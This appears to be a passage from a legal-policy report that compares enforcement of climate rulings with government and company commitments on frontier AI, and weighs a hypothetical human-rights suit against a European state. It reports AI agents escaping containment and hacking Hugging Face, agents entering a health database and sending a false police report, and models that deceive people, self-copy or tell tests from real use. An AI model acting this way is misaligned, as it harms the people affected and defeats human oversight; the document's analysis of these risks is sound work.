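The court gave Colombia's government a few months to produce an action plan and an intergenerational pact, and the government missed the deadlines. National deforestation did not reach zero by 2020 and rose to about 174,000 hectares in 2021. It fell to about 79,000 in 2023, but analysts attributed much of the drop to a new government's policies and to an armed group that restricted clearing in areas it controlled. Deforestation rose by more than 40 percent in 2024. Ordering ministries to write plans can achieve little where an armed group has this much influence over forest loss.

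Brazil's government put far more money into the Climate Fund after President Lula took office in January 2023. Amazon deforestation fell from more than 11,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2022 to about 5,800 in the year to July 2025, still above the court-ordered limit of 3,925 for 2027. Most of the fall probably had little to do with the Supreme Federal Court's forest ruling, because the court issued it in March 2024, more than a year after the government had changed course. The ruling may matter more under a future president who wants to abandon the plan again.

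France took longer to satisfy its judges. In May 2023 the Conseil d'État was still not convinced that the country would reach its 2030 target and ordered further measures by June 2024. A faster fall in emissions let the court close the *Grande-Synthe* case in 2025. New climate measures contributed to that fall, but so did high energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The other major French case shows how hard it is for a court to separate the effects of policy from luck. In 2021 the Paris administrative court ordered the state to make up for emissions above its first cap. The judges put the outstanding excess at 15 million tonnes, after allowing for the drop in 2020, much of which was due to the pandemic. Counting that drop makes sense because a reduction helps the climate equally whatever its cause, but it also means that a government can comply partly by accident.

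The UK government published its third plan in October 2025, after judges found the first two unlawful. British emissions have fallen by more than half since 1990, largely because power companies stopped burning coal. Ministers announced the coal phase-out in 2015, long before either ruling, and the last plant closed in 2024. There is little evidence that the two rulings have cut emissions, though they gave parliament and the public better information about the risks in the government's plans.

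### What can a court do if a government does not comply?

The Committee of Ministers relies mainly on repeated questions and publicity. It can adopt interim resolutions in more complex cases that need special attention. At its March 2026 meeting, the committee took 42 decisions and adopted only two interim resolutions, both in cases against Turkey, according to the Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR rulings* (2026).

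The committee's strongest legal step is an infringement proceeding, in which two thirds of its members vote to ask the court whether a state has failed to obey a judgment. The committee has done this only twice, over the jailing of an opposition politician in Azerbaijan and of the philanthropist Osman Kavala in Turkey. The court cannot fine a state that loses, and Turkey kept Kavala in prison after the ruling. Heri considers the step unlikely against Switzerland. The committee's members represent governments that could face the same demands, so they have a reason not to interpret the judgment too strictly.

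National courts can sometimes impose financial penalties. In an air pollution case, the Conseil d'État ordered the French state to pay a total of €40 million between 2021 and 2023 for failing to bring cities within legal limits. Much of the first €10 million went to public agencies, so the state was partly paying itself. The same court imposed no penalty in *Grande-Synthe*. In *Klimaatzaak*, the Brussels Court of Appeal postponed its decision on penalties until it had more recent emissions figures.

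Penalties can embarrass ministers, but even €40 million is very little in a national budget. A penalty large enough to change policy would come from taxpayers and might use money the government needs to cut emissions.

Claimants can also go back to court, as they have in France, Germany and the UK. The threat of another defeat gives officials a reason to take the first ruling seriously, and a second case can rely on what the government said in the first. But claimants have to pay for each case, and emissions continue while they litigate. The British campaigners first won in July 2022 and waited until October 2025 for a plan that was meant to satisfy the courts.

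Most of the governments that lost complied at least formally, even though no court had threatened them with large penalties. Ministers in these countries generally obey judges, and openly refusing would damage their own authority as well as the court's. This pressure works best when the order is precise. The Dutch government could not easily claim that a 20 percent cut satisfied an order for 25 percent, whereas Switzerland could argue for two years about what counts as a carbon budget.

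### Laws against climate suits

Some governments have tried to prevent such cases instead of contesting them. New Zealand's government announced plans to shield companies from climate claims after the country's Supreme Court let Mike Smith, a Māori climate activist, sue the dairy company Fonterra and six others. Bavaria has pushed for legislation against climate suits in Germany.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that told the attorney general to act against state climate laws and lawsuits. The Justice Department then sued Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from suing oil companies. Hawaii filed its suit anyway. In Montana, the young claimants in *Held* had won the right to have agencies consider emissions. The legislature responded in 2025 by passing a law under which environmental reviews inform agencies but do not give them power to refuse a permit.

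Most of these efforts protect companies, and a legislature can fairly easily abolish a negligence claim or amend a planning statute. Protecting the government itself is harder when its duty comes from a constitution or a human rights treaty. Montana's legislators, for example, could change the review law but could not remove the constitutional right to a clean and healthful environment by ordinary statute.

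Politicians who want to limit rights-based suits therefore have to change who may sue, how judges interpret the rights or whether the country remains bound by them. A Dutch coalition agreed in 2024 to make it harder for groups with idealistic aims to sue in the public interest, but the government fell the following year. The Swiss government supported a parliamentary proposal to bind the European Court to a narrower, text-based reading of the Convention, according to Heri. Calls for Switzerland to leave the Convention did not win a majority. Because these proposals would affect far more than climate policy, they are harder to pass and would do more damage if passed.

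### Do enforceable pledges make governments promise less?

If courts can enforce a pledge, or use it as evidence, a cautious government has a reason to make a weaker one. Experience with the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, supports this. Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to exceed its target by a wide margin, and Japan and Russia refused to take on targets for a second period. Almost every country later joined the Paris Agreement, which does not oblige governments to achieve their targets.

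National rulings have not had an equally visible effect on headline targets. Several governments adopted higher targets after losing:

- **Germany** raised its 2030 target by 10 percentage points.
- **Ireland** passed a statute in 2021 that aims to cut emissions by 51 percent between 2018 and 2030.
- **Switzerland** pledged in January 2025 to cut emissions by at least 65 percent from 1990 levels by 2035.
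- **South Korea** announced in November 2025 that it would cut emissions by 53 to 61 percent from 2018 levels by 2035.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because these governments might have promised just as much, or even more, if nobody had sued them. The Irish coalition had agreed on roughly the same target in June 2020, a month before the government lost in court. Swiss law already required an average cut of at least 64 percent between 2031 and 2040, so the new Swiss pledge added almost nothing. The lower end of South Korea's range matches a straight-line cut from 2018 emissions to net zero in 2050. Under the Paris Agreement, each pledge is also supposed to go further than the last, and EU members face rising European targets.

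A simple comparison between countries that lost climate cases and countries that did not is also unreliable, because claimants tend to sue where courts are independent and environmental groups are strong, and governments there may be more ambitious to begin with. A better test would follow similar governments before and after their courts began to enforce pledges, but the main rulings are too few and too recent to give a convincing answer.

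Evidence from three countries suggests that governments weaken the parts of a commitment that judges can check. Germany kept its 65 percent emissions target but abolished the duty to correct each sector's overshoot. The Netherlands wrote a 55 percent target into its climate statute but required ministers only to strive for it, then relied in court on the difference between striving for the target and having to meet it. Switzerland accepted a 2030 target but would not calculate a fair-share emissions budget or create an independent council that might find the target too low.

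Governments have other reasons for such choices. German ministers argued that a single national total let them cut emissions where it was cheapest, and the Dutch wording allows for bad luck such as a cold winter. Still, a government that wants credit for an ambitious target without the legal risk can keep the target and weaken the duties attached to it, a change that a comparison of headline targets alone would miss.

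## What governments have committed to on frontier AI

Governments have not yet promised to keep the risks of frontier AI below any stated level. Since 2023 they have signed declarations about those risks, and some have passed laws, but most of the firm duties in those laws fall on AI companies. A litigant's case would therefore depend largely on which verb governments used in a commitment, who has to act, whether it includes a date or number, and how easily a later government can withdraw from it.

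### Summit declarations

At a summit in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

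The promise attached to this warning was much weaker. The governments resolved to cooperate to identify and understand the risks "and as appropriate act". They also planned to build "respective risk-based policies", which left each country to decide its own policy. They set no numerical target or deadline, though they hoped to meet again in 2024.

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* at the AI Seoul Summit. They described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission (paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4).

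In paragraph W3, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The British government, which co-chaired the Seoul summit, headlined its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but a government could have done everything in W3 without adopting a threshold.

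The closing statement of the French summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and the UK declined to sign it. In November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's own framework (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted another meeting, which produced the declaration published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but only nine companies, without Sakana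 AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments but not the missing company. The French and Dutch copies include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

The signatories used firmer verbs than in Bletchley or Seoul. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut down models under their control. They also promise to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

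That qualification does not apply to a separate promise in which all the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", backed by independent evaluation. However, the promise covers only standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so there is nothing to comply with in a country that has none.

The clearest promise governments make on their own is to "commit to offer" whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Anyone can check whether a country has such a channel, although the governments set no date for opening one. They only "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks on liability for large-scale damage.

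The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The declaration therefore leaves out the two countries where companies build most of the leading models.

### Britain's promise to legislate

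In its June 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but in July's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to introduce, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". It has not introduced such a bill.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the UK government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". His written statement to parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), announced no frontier AI bill. It said ministers were "considering" how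 an existing bill on cybersecurity could deal with AI-driven attacks and loss of control.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to that bill, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The powers would reach a developer indirectly, for instance through an energy company that relied on its model. Ministers would have no duty to use them. The bill was still going through parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

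Britain's AI Security Institute currently tests new models before release only if the companies agree. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He argued that American and Chinese companies build the leading models and that Britain could lose access to them if it passed such a law. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him calling that loss "counterproductive".

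There is some evidence for this worry, but it is weak. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. The UK delays happened without a frontier AI statute, and the rate in the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher. The manifesto promise remains unfulfilled, and a senior minister is now arguing against the kind of law it seemed to offer.

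### An American order that lasted less than fifteen months

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 was more specific than any of the summit declarations. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training very large models, including the results of their safety tests. The requirement covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a new law from Congress.

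President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, along with dozens of others. He did not have to consult the public or show that the risks had fallen. The order had also contained a standard clause stating that it created no rights enforceable against the government. It was an adopted policy with legal effect on companies, but it offered very little to members of the public who wanted it to continue.

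### Statutes in the EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is harder to undo. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model "shall" evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

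The number in the Act determines which models the duties cover, not how much risk is acceptable. It resembles a climate rule that determines which factories must control their emissions but doesn't limit how much they may emit. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can comply, and under it they define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The duties also fall mainly on companies. The Commission "may" fine a provider or restrict a model, which leaves it considerable discretion.

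The EU's legislature can still change the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties for models with systemic risk.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold, set by decree at 10²⁶ operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way of monitoring and responding to accidents. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any.

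The Korean statute also places a duty on the government itself by requiring the science minister to adopt a national AI plan every three years. The plan must cover safety and trust, but its main purpose is to promote the industry and make the country more competitive.

### A treaty with wide exceptions

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the UK, the United States and the EU signed it on the first day. Signing does not bind a country to carry out a treaty's main duties; the country must also ratify it. The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. None ratified it in the first year.

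The convention's verbs are those of a binding treaty. Each party "shall" adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. But the convention contains no measure of how safe a system has to be, and it has several exceptions:

- **National defence:** The convention does not apply.
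- **National security:** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, though it must still respect international law.
- **Research and development:** Systems not yet available for use are outside the convention, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies:** A party must address the risks they create, but may use "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's obligations to them directly.

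The last two matter most for frontier AI, because private companies build the models and some of the risks arise before release. A party can leave the convention with a little over three months' notice, compared with a year for the Paris Agreement.

### What companies promised

In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are separate from the ministers' statement. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the French summit and to explain in them when a model's risks would become intolerable. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This was firmer than anything the governments promised that week, but the commitments were voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds.

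A company can also rewrite such a commitment. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which it could do without anyone else's approval. It argued that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on. The Dutch government had made a similar argument about cutting emissions, but had to defend it in court.

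### How close these texts come to a climate target

| Text | Form | Operative verb | Who must act | Date or number | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Statement | "resolve" to cooperate | Governments | None | A government stops following it |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Statement | "plan to collaborate" | Governments | Proposals before February 2025 | A government stops following it |
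| Paris Call | Statement | "commit" | Governments and companies | None | A signatory stops following it |
| UK promise to legislate | Statement | "seek to establish" | UK government | None | Ministers drop it |
| US executive order | Policy | "shall" require reports | Federal agencies, then companies | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Statute | "shall" evaluate and mitigate | Mainly companies | 10²⁵ operations | New EU legislation |
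| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | Must reduce risks; must adopt a plan | Companies; science minister | 10²⁶ operations; a plan every three years | New Korean legislation |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | "shall" adopt measures | States that ratify | None | Notice of just over three months |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company pledge | "commit" | 16 companies | Frameworks before February 2025 | A company changes its policy |

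The two statutes have the same legal form as the climate laws that French, Irish and English judges enforced. But those laws told governments what to achieve or what their plans had to contain, while the AI statutes mostly tell companies what to do. South Korea's requirement for a three-year plan is closest to the duty that Irish ministers breached with their vague climate plan, but the Korean statute sets no safety objective comparable to Ireland's 2050 climate objective.

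The Council of Europe's convention requires states themselves to prevent harm, which makes it closer to the positive obligations in the European climate cases. Like the UNFCCC in 1992, it does not specify how much they must do.

The Bletchley and Seoul texts most resemble the climate conference resolutions that the Dutch courts used in Urgenda. They show that many governments recognised the danger and thought they had a part in preventing it. But they lack anything like the range of 25 to 40 percent for emissions cuts. The thresholds that ministers in Seoul planned to work on might have filled that gap if governments had later agreed on them.

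## Testing a lawsuit over a frontier AI commitment

Nobody appears to have sued a government yet for doing too little about frontier AI. The closest cases are American suits against the companies that build the models. Judges dismissed two early suits without considering whether the companies' safety measures were good enough. Some of the judges' reasons would be obstacles for claimants in any country, while others apply only in American federal courts.

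### "A court of law, not a town hall meeting"

In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. The judge accepted that AI might well raise "grave concerns for society" but wrote that the claimants needed to understand they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge thought their complaint included policy grievances that federal courts could not resolve.

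Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, made a more focused attempt a year later. After two years of failing to persuade state legislators to regulate AI, he asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted better safety measures. He explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted the company to meet standards it had itself endorsed, such as its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. Hunt was therefore partly trying to enforce OpenAI's own pledge, although he sued for product liability, negligence and public nuisance.

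In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* for lack of standing. Hunt had listed harms that "could" or "may" happen, such as job losses and damage to Hawaiian culture, but federal law requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". His expertise in AI safety did not give him a more personal stake than any other resident had. A ban on OpenAI would not have removed the danger, because other companies could have kept offering similar systems in Hawaii.

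Hunt hoped that climate cases would support his lawsuit. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though new rules might slow warming only slightly. The Hawaii judge replied that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, whereas Hunt had no such statutory right. According to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), Hunt also relied on a 2024 settlement in which Hawaii promised a group of young climate claimants that it would decarbonise its transport system. He invoked Hawaii's public trust doctrine as well, but the judge dismissed that claim for good because the doctrine sets out the state's duties to protect natural resources and OpenAI is a private company.

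The judge let Hunt rewrite his other claims, and that October Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an injunction. OpenAI responded that he was still describing possible future harms and that shutting it out of Hawaii would not prevent them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

Later claimants could point to more concrete events. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack in a California state court. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in another state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations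 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, in which AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The claimants want a freeze on frontier models until safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026).

The federal standing rules that defeated Hunt do not apply in California state courts, although private claimants under the state's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. The incidents also make the danger less speculative, but most were computer intrusions, and the claimants will have to persuade a judge that these justify a freeze intended to prevent much worse harm.

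### A claim against a European government

A European claimant could instead sue the state on human rights grounds. For example, a country that joined the Seoul statement of May 2024, and so said it would work with others on risk thresholds for frontier AI, might by the end of 2026 have neither set any thresholds nor assessed the danger to its own population. An association with 5,000 members could then ask the national courts to order the government to do both. No court has decided such a case, so its chances have to be inferred from rulings about other dangers.

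The association should argue that the European Convention on Human Rights creates the duty, and use the Seoul statement as evidence of what the government knew. It would be unwise to argue that the statement is itself binding, because the phrase "plan to collaborate" is far too vague to create a legitimate expectation.

### Standing outside climate law

*KlimaSeniorinnen* would be the association's best precedent on standing. The European Court's reasons for letting associations sue, such as the cost and complexity of climate cases, also apply to frontier AI. Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States’ Positive Obligations*, thinks the court's new approach to standing could affect many other areas where harm is systemic and its causes are hard to separate. AI fits this description, though she does not mention it.

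The court has since refused to extend its climate rule on associations to a pollution case. *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (January 2025) concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste around Naples. The court ruled for residents of the affected towns but turned away the associations that had joined them, because it did not think the special reasons for the climate rule applied. An AI association would have to explain why its case is more like global warming than like toxic waste. It could argue that the residents near Naples were able to sue for themselves, whereas the risks from an AI model are not concentrated on people who live nearby.

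If the association failed, individuals would struggle to take its place. Someone an AI system had already harmed, such as a patient whose medical records an agent had stolen, might have standing. But the patient's complaint would probably be about data security, and a court could decide it without considering catastrophic risk.

National law matters more at this stage. Dutch courts apply their own standing rules, so Urgenda could rely on the Convention for the benefit of Dutch residents. In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets only "victims" as defined by the European Court sue, so the same association might never get a hearing.

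### From a rubbish tip to an AI model

The association would rely on Article 2 of the Convention, which protects the right to life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life. Its Article 2 argument would start from *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the 2004 ruling on a methane explosion near Istanbul that killed 39 people. Two years before the explosion, experts had warned the authorities that nothing had been done to prevent one.

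The European Court held that Article 2 applies to any activity, public or private, that may put lives at risk. For dangerous activities, the state must have rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, inform the public, and have a procedure for identifying failures. Governments do not run frontier AI companies, but on this reasoning they cannot leave a dangerous private industry unregulated. The duty to regulate also protects the public in general, so the association would not have to identify who might die.

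Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, argues that any new technology that influences human behaviour calls for a legal analysis of its effects on the right to life. She found that writing on AI and human rights focused on issues such as privacy, free expression and discrimination, and that nobody had studied the right to life in depth. The articles she introduces deal mainly with weapons, humanitarian aid, space and supply chains. The association would therefore find little scholarship on whether Article 2 covers a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public.

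The government would reply that methane in a rubbish tip is a known hazard in a known place, while an AI catastrophe has never happened. It could cite *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about mudslides that hit the Caucasus town of Tyrnauz in July 2000. Officials had failed to repair a dam damaged the year before and ignored a research institute's requests for observation posts to warn residents. Russia lost, but the court stressed that the hazard was imminent and clearly identifiable, and that mudslides regularly struck the area. Nobody can similarly identify when or where an AI system might cause mass deaths.

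Two other rulings weaken this objection. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a father and son who lived near a gold works complained about its use of cyanide, which had leaked into local rivers. They could not prove that cyanide had worsened the son's asthma, but the court still found a breach of Article 8 because the authorities had not properly assessed the risks. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the court held that scientific uncertainty about the effects of the waste on particular people did not excuse Italy from protecting them. In both cases, though, the dangerous substance was already in the environment, and the uncertainty was about how much harm it did.

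The association's chances would therefore depend on which danger it put first. AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening, and an attack that shuts down a hospital can cost lives. It is less clear how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The danger that AI systems might permanently escape human control is the most serious of the three and the hardest to prove. A careful lawyer would begin with cyberattacks on hospitals and present the other dangers as reasons for a wider assessment, even if the association's members care most about loss of control.

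### What the government knew

Knowledge should be the easiest point for the association to prove, because ministers who endorsed the warnings at Bletchley and Seoul could not plausibly deny knowing of the danger.

The companies have also issued warnings. As Irreplaceable Education Fund points out, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A government that had read this warning would need a reason not to investigate, even though companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in documents for investors.

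But the declarations describe a potential for harm, and a government can believe that harm is possible without believing that there is a "real and immediate risk" of it. In climate cases, states had accepted that dangerous warming was under way. Here the government could say that it signed as a precaution and that later evidence had reassured it. That defence would be stronger if the government had gathered evidence itself. Britain, for example, could point to its AI Security Institute, which tests new models. The imaginary government has made no such investigation, and the association would argue that the state cannot rely on uncertainty it has not tried to reduce.

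Sulyok (2024) makes a broader version of this argument in *Transforming the Rule of Law in Environmental and Climate Litigation*. She suggests that a policy is arbitrary if the state pursues it while fully aware of catastrophic long-term harm to future generations. She names AI as one of the threats to them but analyzes only the environment. Her argument also depends on "robust scientific insights" into the harm, which climate claimants can supply more easily than AI claimants.

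### What experts agree on

The nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Some 30 governments nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line but did not approve this report that way, so a state could more easily dispute its findings without contradicting its own delegates.

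The experts agreed on several points that would help the association. Models were quickly becoming more capable, and criminals and state-backed hackers were already using them. In 2025 several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological or chemical weapons. The experts also found that tests before release do not reliably show how a model will behave in use, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

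They disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Some thought it implausible, others likely, and a third group fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. They were also unsure whether AI would help attackers more than defenders in the long run, and the developers' weapons tests had not established whether the systems were dangerous or safe. Five months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack left the disagreement about permanent loss of control unsettled, but it shows how quickly an assessment of AI can become dated. By contrast, the IPCC's range of 25 to 40 percent was still usable twelve years after publication.

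None of the available measures has all the properties that made the IPCC's range useful in court:

| Possible measure | Is it a number? | Have governments endorsed it? | Is it tied to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds, such as 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Yes, in the EU | Only loosely |
| Companies' own capability thresholds | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes, but often vaguely |
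| The *International AI Safety Report* | Rarely | They commissioned it but did not approve the text | Yes, in words |

They also don't determine how much one country has to do.

A judge has no accepted way of deciding which estimate of catastrophic AI risk is closest to the truth. Under Dutch law, by comparison, the chance that an accident at a chemical plant would kill someone living nearby must generally be no more than one in a million a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from records of how often tanks and valves fail, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. He was not describing the risk to one person or over a fixed period, but if we treat his figure, for illustration, as a person's chance of death within ten years, it comes to about 2.8 percent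 a year, or 28,000 times the Dutch limit. A sceptic who put the ten-year risk at one in 100,000 would be right at the limit.

A judge also cannot ask whether a policy fails under every reasonable estimate, because estimates of the danger from AI are too far apart. That test might have worked for Switzerland's carbon budget. But the disagreement does not justify doing nothing, because a government has a strong reason to find out more if serious experts disagree by a factor of thousands about a danger to life.

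### One government's share of the danger

In *Urgenda*, the Netherlands was responsible for its own half a percent of world emissions. Most European countries have no leading AI developer and so contribute little to creating the danger. Their governments could argue that the United States and China should deal with it.

The association can answer by citing *Budayeva*, in which Russia could not have stopped the mud at its source but could have repaired the dam and warned the town. A government without any frontier developers can likewise find out which hospitals, power grids and laboratories are most exposed and prepare them for an attack. It can also regulate how people use foreign models on its territory. Britain could do more, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

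These measures would also make causation easier to prove. *KlimaSeniorinnen* requires only that a reasonable measure could have had "a real prospect" of reducing the harm. If one small country demanded safety tests, an American company might not change how it trains its models, but better security in that country's hospitals could reduce the damage from an attack whatever the company did.

Stoyanova argues that the European Court did not apply this test when it decided that Switzerland had broken the Convention. In her view, it avoided the problem of causation by describing the state's duties abstractly and by mixing procedural failures with substantive ones. Someone suing over an AI commitment might benefit if judges did the same. But a cautious court could cite her criticism as a reason not to extend the ruling to AI, whose dangers are much less certain than those of climate change.

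An EU member state could also cite the AI Act in its defence, since the Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and may prevent member states from adding their own thresholds. Under *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), a state remains bound by the Convention after transferring powers to the EU, but if EU law leaves it no choice, the European Court of Human Rights presumes that the EU protects rights well enough. The association could still ask for a national assessment and for protection of public services, which remain largely the state's responsibility.

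The Netherlands and Britain therefore each have a drawback for claimants. The Netherlands has generous standing rules but must follow the AI Act, while Britain can set its own thresholds but allows only victims to bring human rights claims.

### A numerical limit or a duty to assess

The association could ask for a limit on the danger itself, such as a maximum probability of mass deaths, or for an order that made the government do its homework:

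| | Numerical limit | Duties to assess, set thresholds, publish and update |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge must decide | How much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | Whether the government has done the work |
| What the claimant must prove | That the risk exceeds an accepted number | That the risk is serious enough to need an assessment |
| Closest climate rulings | *Urgenda* | *Neubauer*, *KlimaSeniorinnen* and the Norwegian oil case |
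| The government's easiest way out | Disputing the estimate | Choosing a lenient threshold |
| Direct effect on AI models | Could keep some off the market | None |

A claim for a numerical limit would almost certainly fail, because no agreed minimum exists like the one in *Urgenda*. A judge could copy a computing threshold from the AI Act, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model just below the threshold may not be safe.

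The procedural claim is much stronger, especially the duty to assess, which *Tătar* and the Norwegian oil case support. A duty to publish the results follows fairly naturally from the emphasis on public information in *Öneryıldız*.

The duty to set thresholds is harder to establish. The association would compare it with the duty to quantify emissions in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The government would answer that it could control AI by other means, such as licensing, inspections or strict liability. It could add that there is no agreed method for turning a model's capabilities into a threshold. A judge might reasonably order the government to decide how it will recognise an unacceptable danger, without requiring a particular kind of threshold.

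An order of this kind could be fairly simple. The government might have twelve months to publish an assessment of the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It would then have to explain which capabilities it considers intolerable without safeguards and what it would do if a model had them. It would have to review its answers at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident.

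The government could comply by publishing a report with little substance and setting a threshold that no model was likely to reach. That is a serious weakness, as Switzerland's treatment of its carbon budget shows. But the government would have had to explain itself in public. If a model later crossed the threshold and ministers did nothing, the next claimant could compare their inaction with the government's published standard, and the case would become an ordinary implementation suit.

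Procedural duties also suit a technology that changes quickly. The Swiss women first wrote to their government in 2016 and won eight years later, in 2024. If an AI case took that long, a limit that experts proposed at the start would be out of date by the end, but a duty to keep an assessment current would still make sense. But a court could protect people from a danger that arose during the case only if it was willing to grant urgent interim relief.

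The association would have a reasonable chance of winning an order to assess the danger if a national court let it sue and if it led with harms already occurring. Its chances would be poorer at the European Court of Human Rights.

### Would such rulings do more harm than good?

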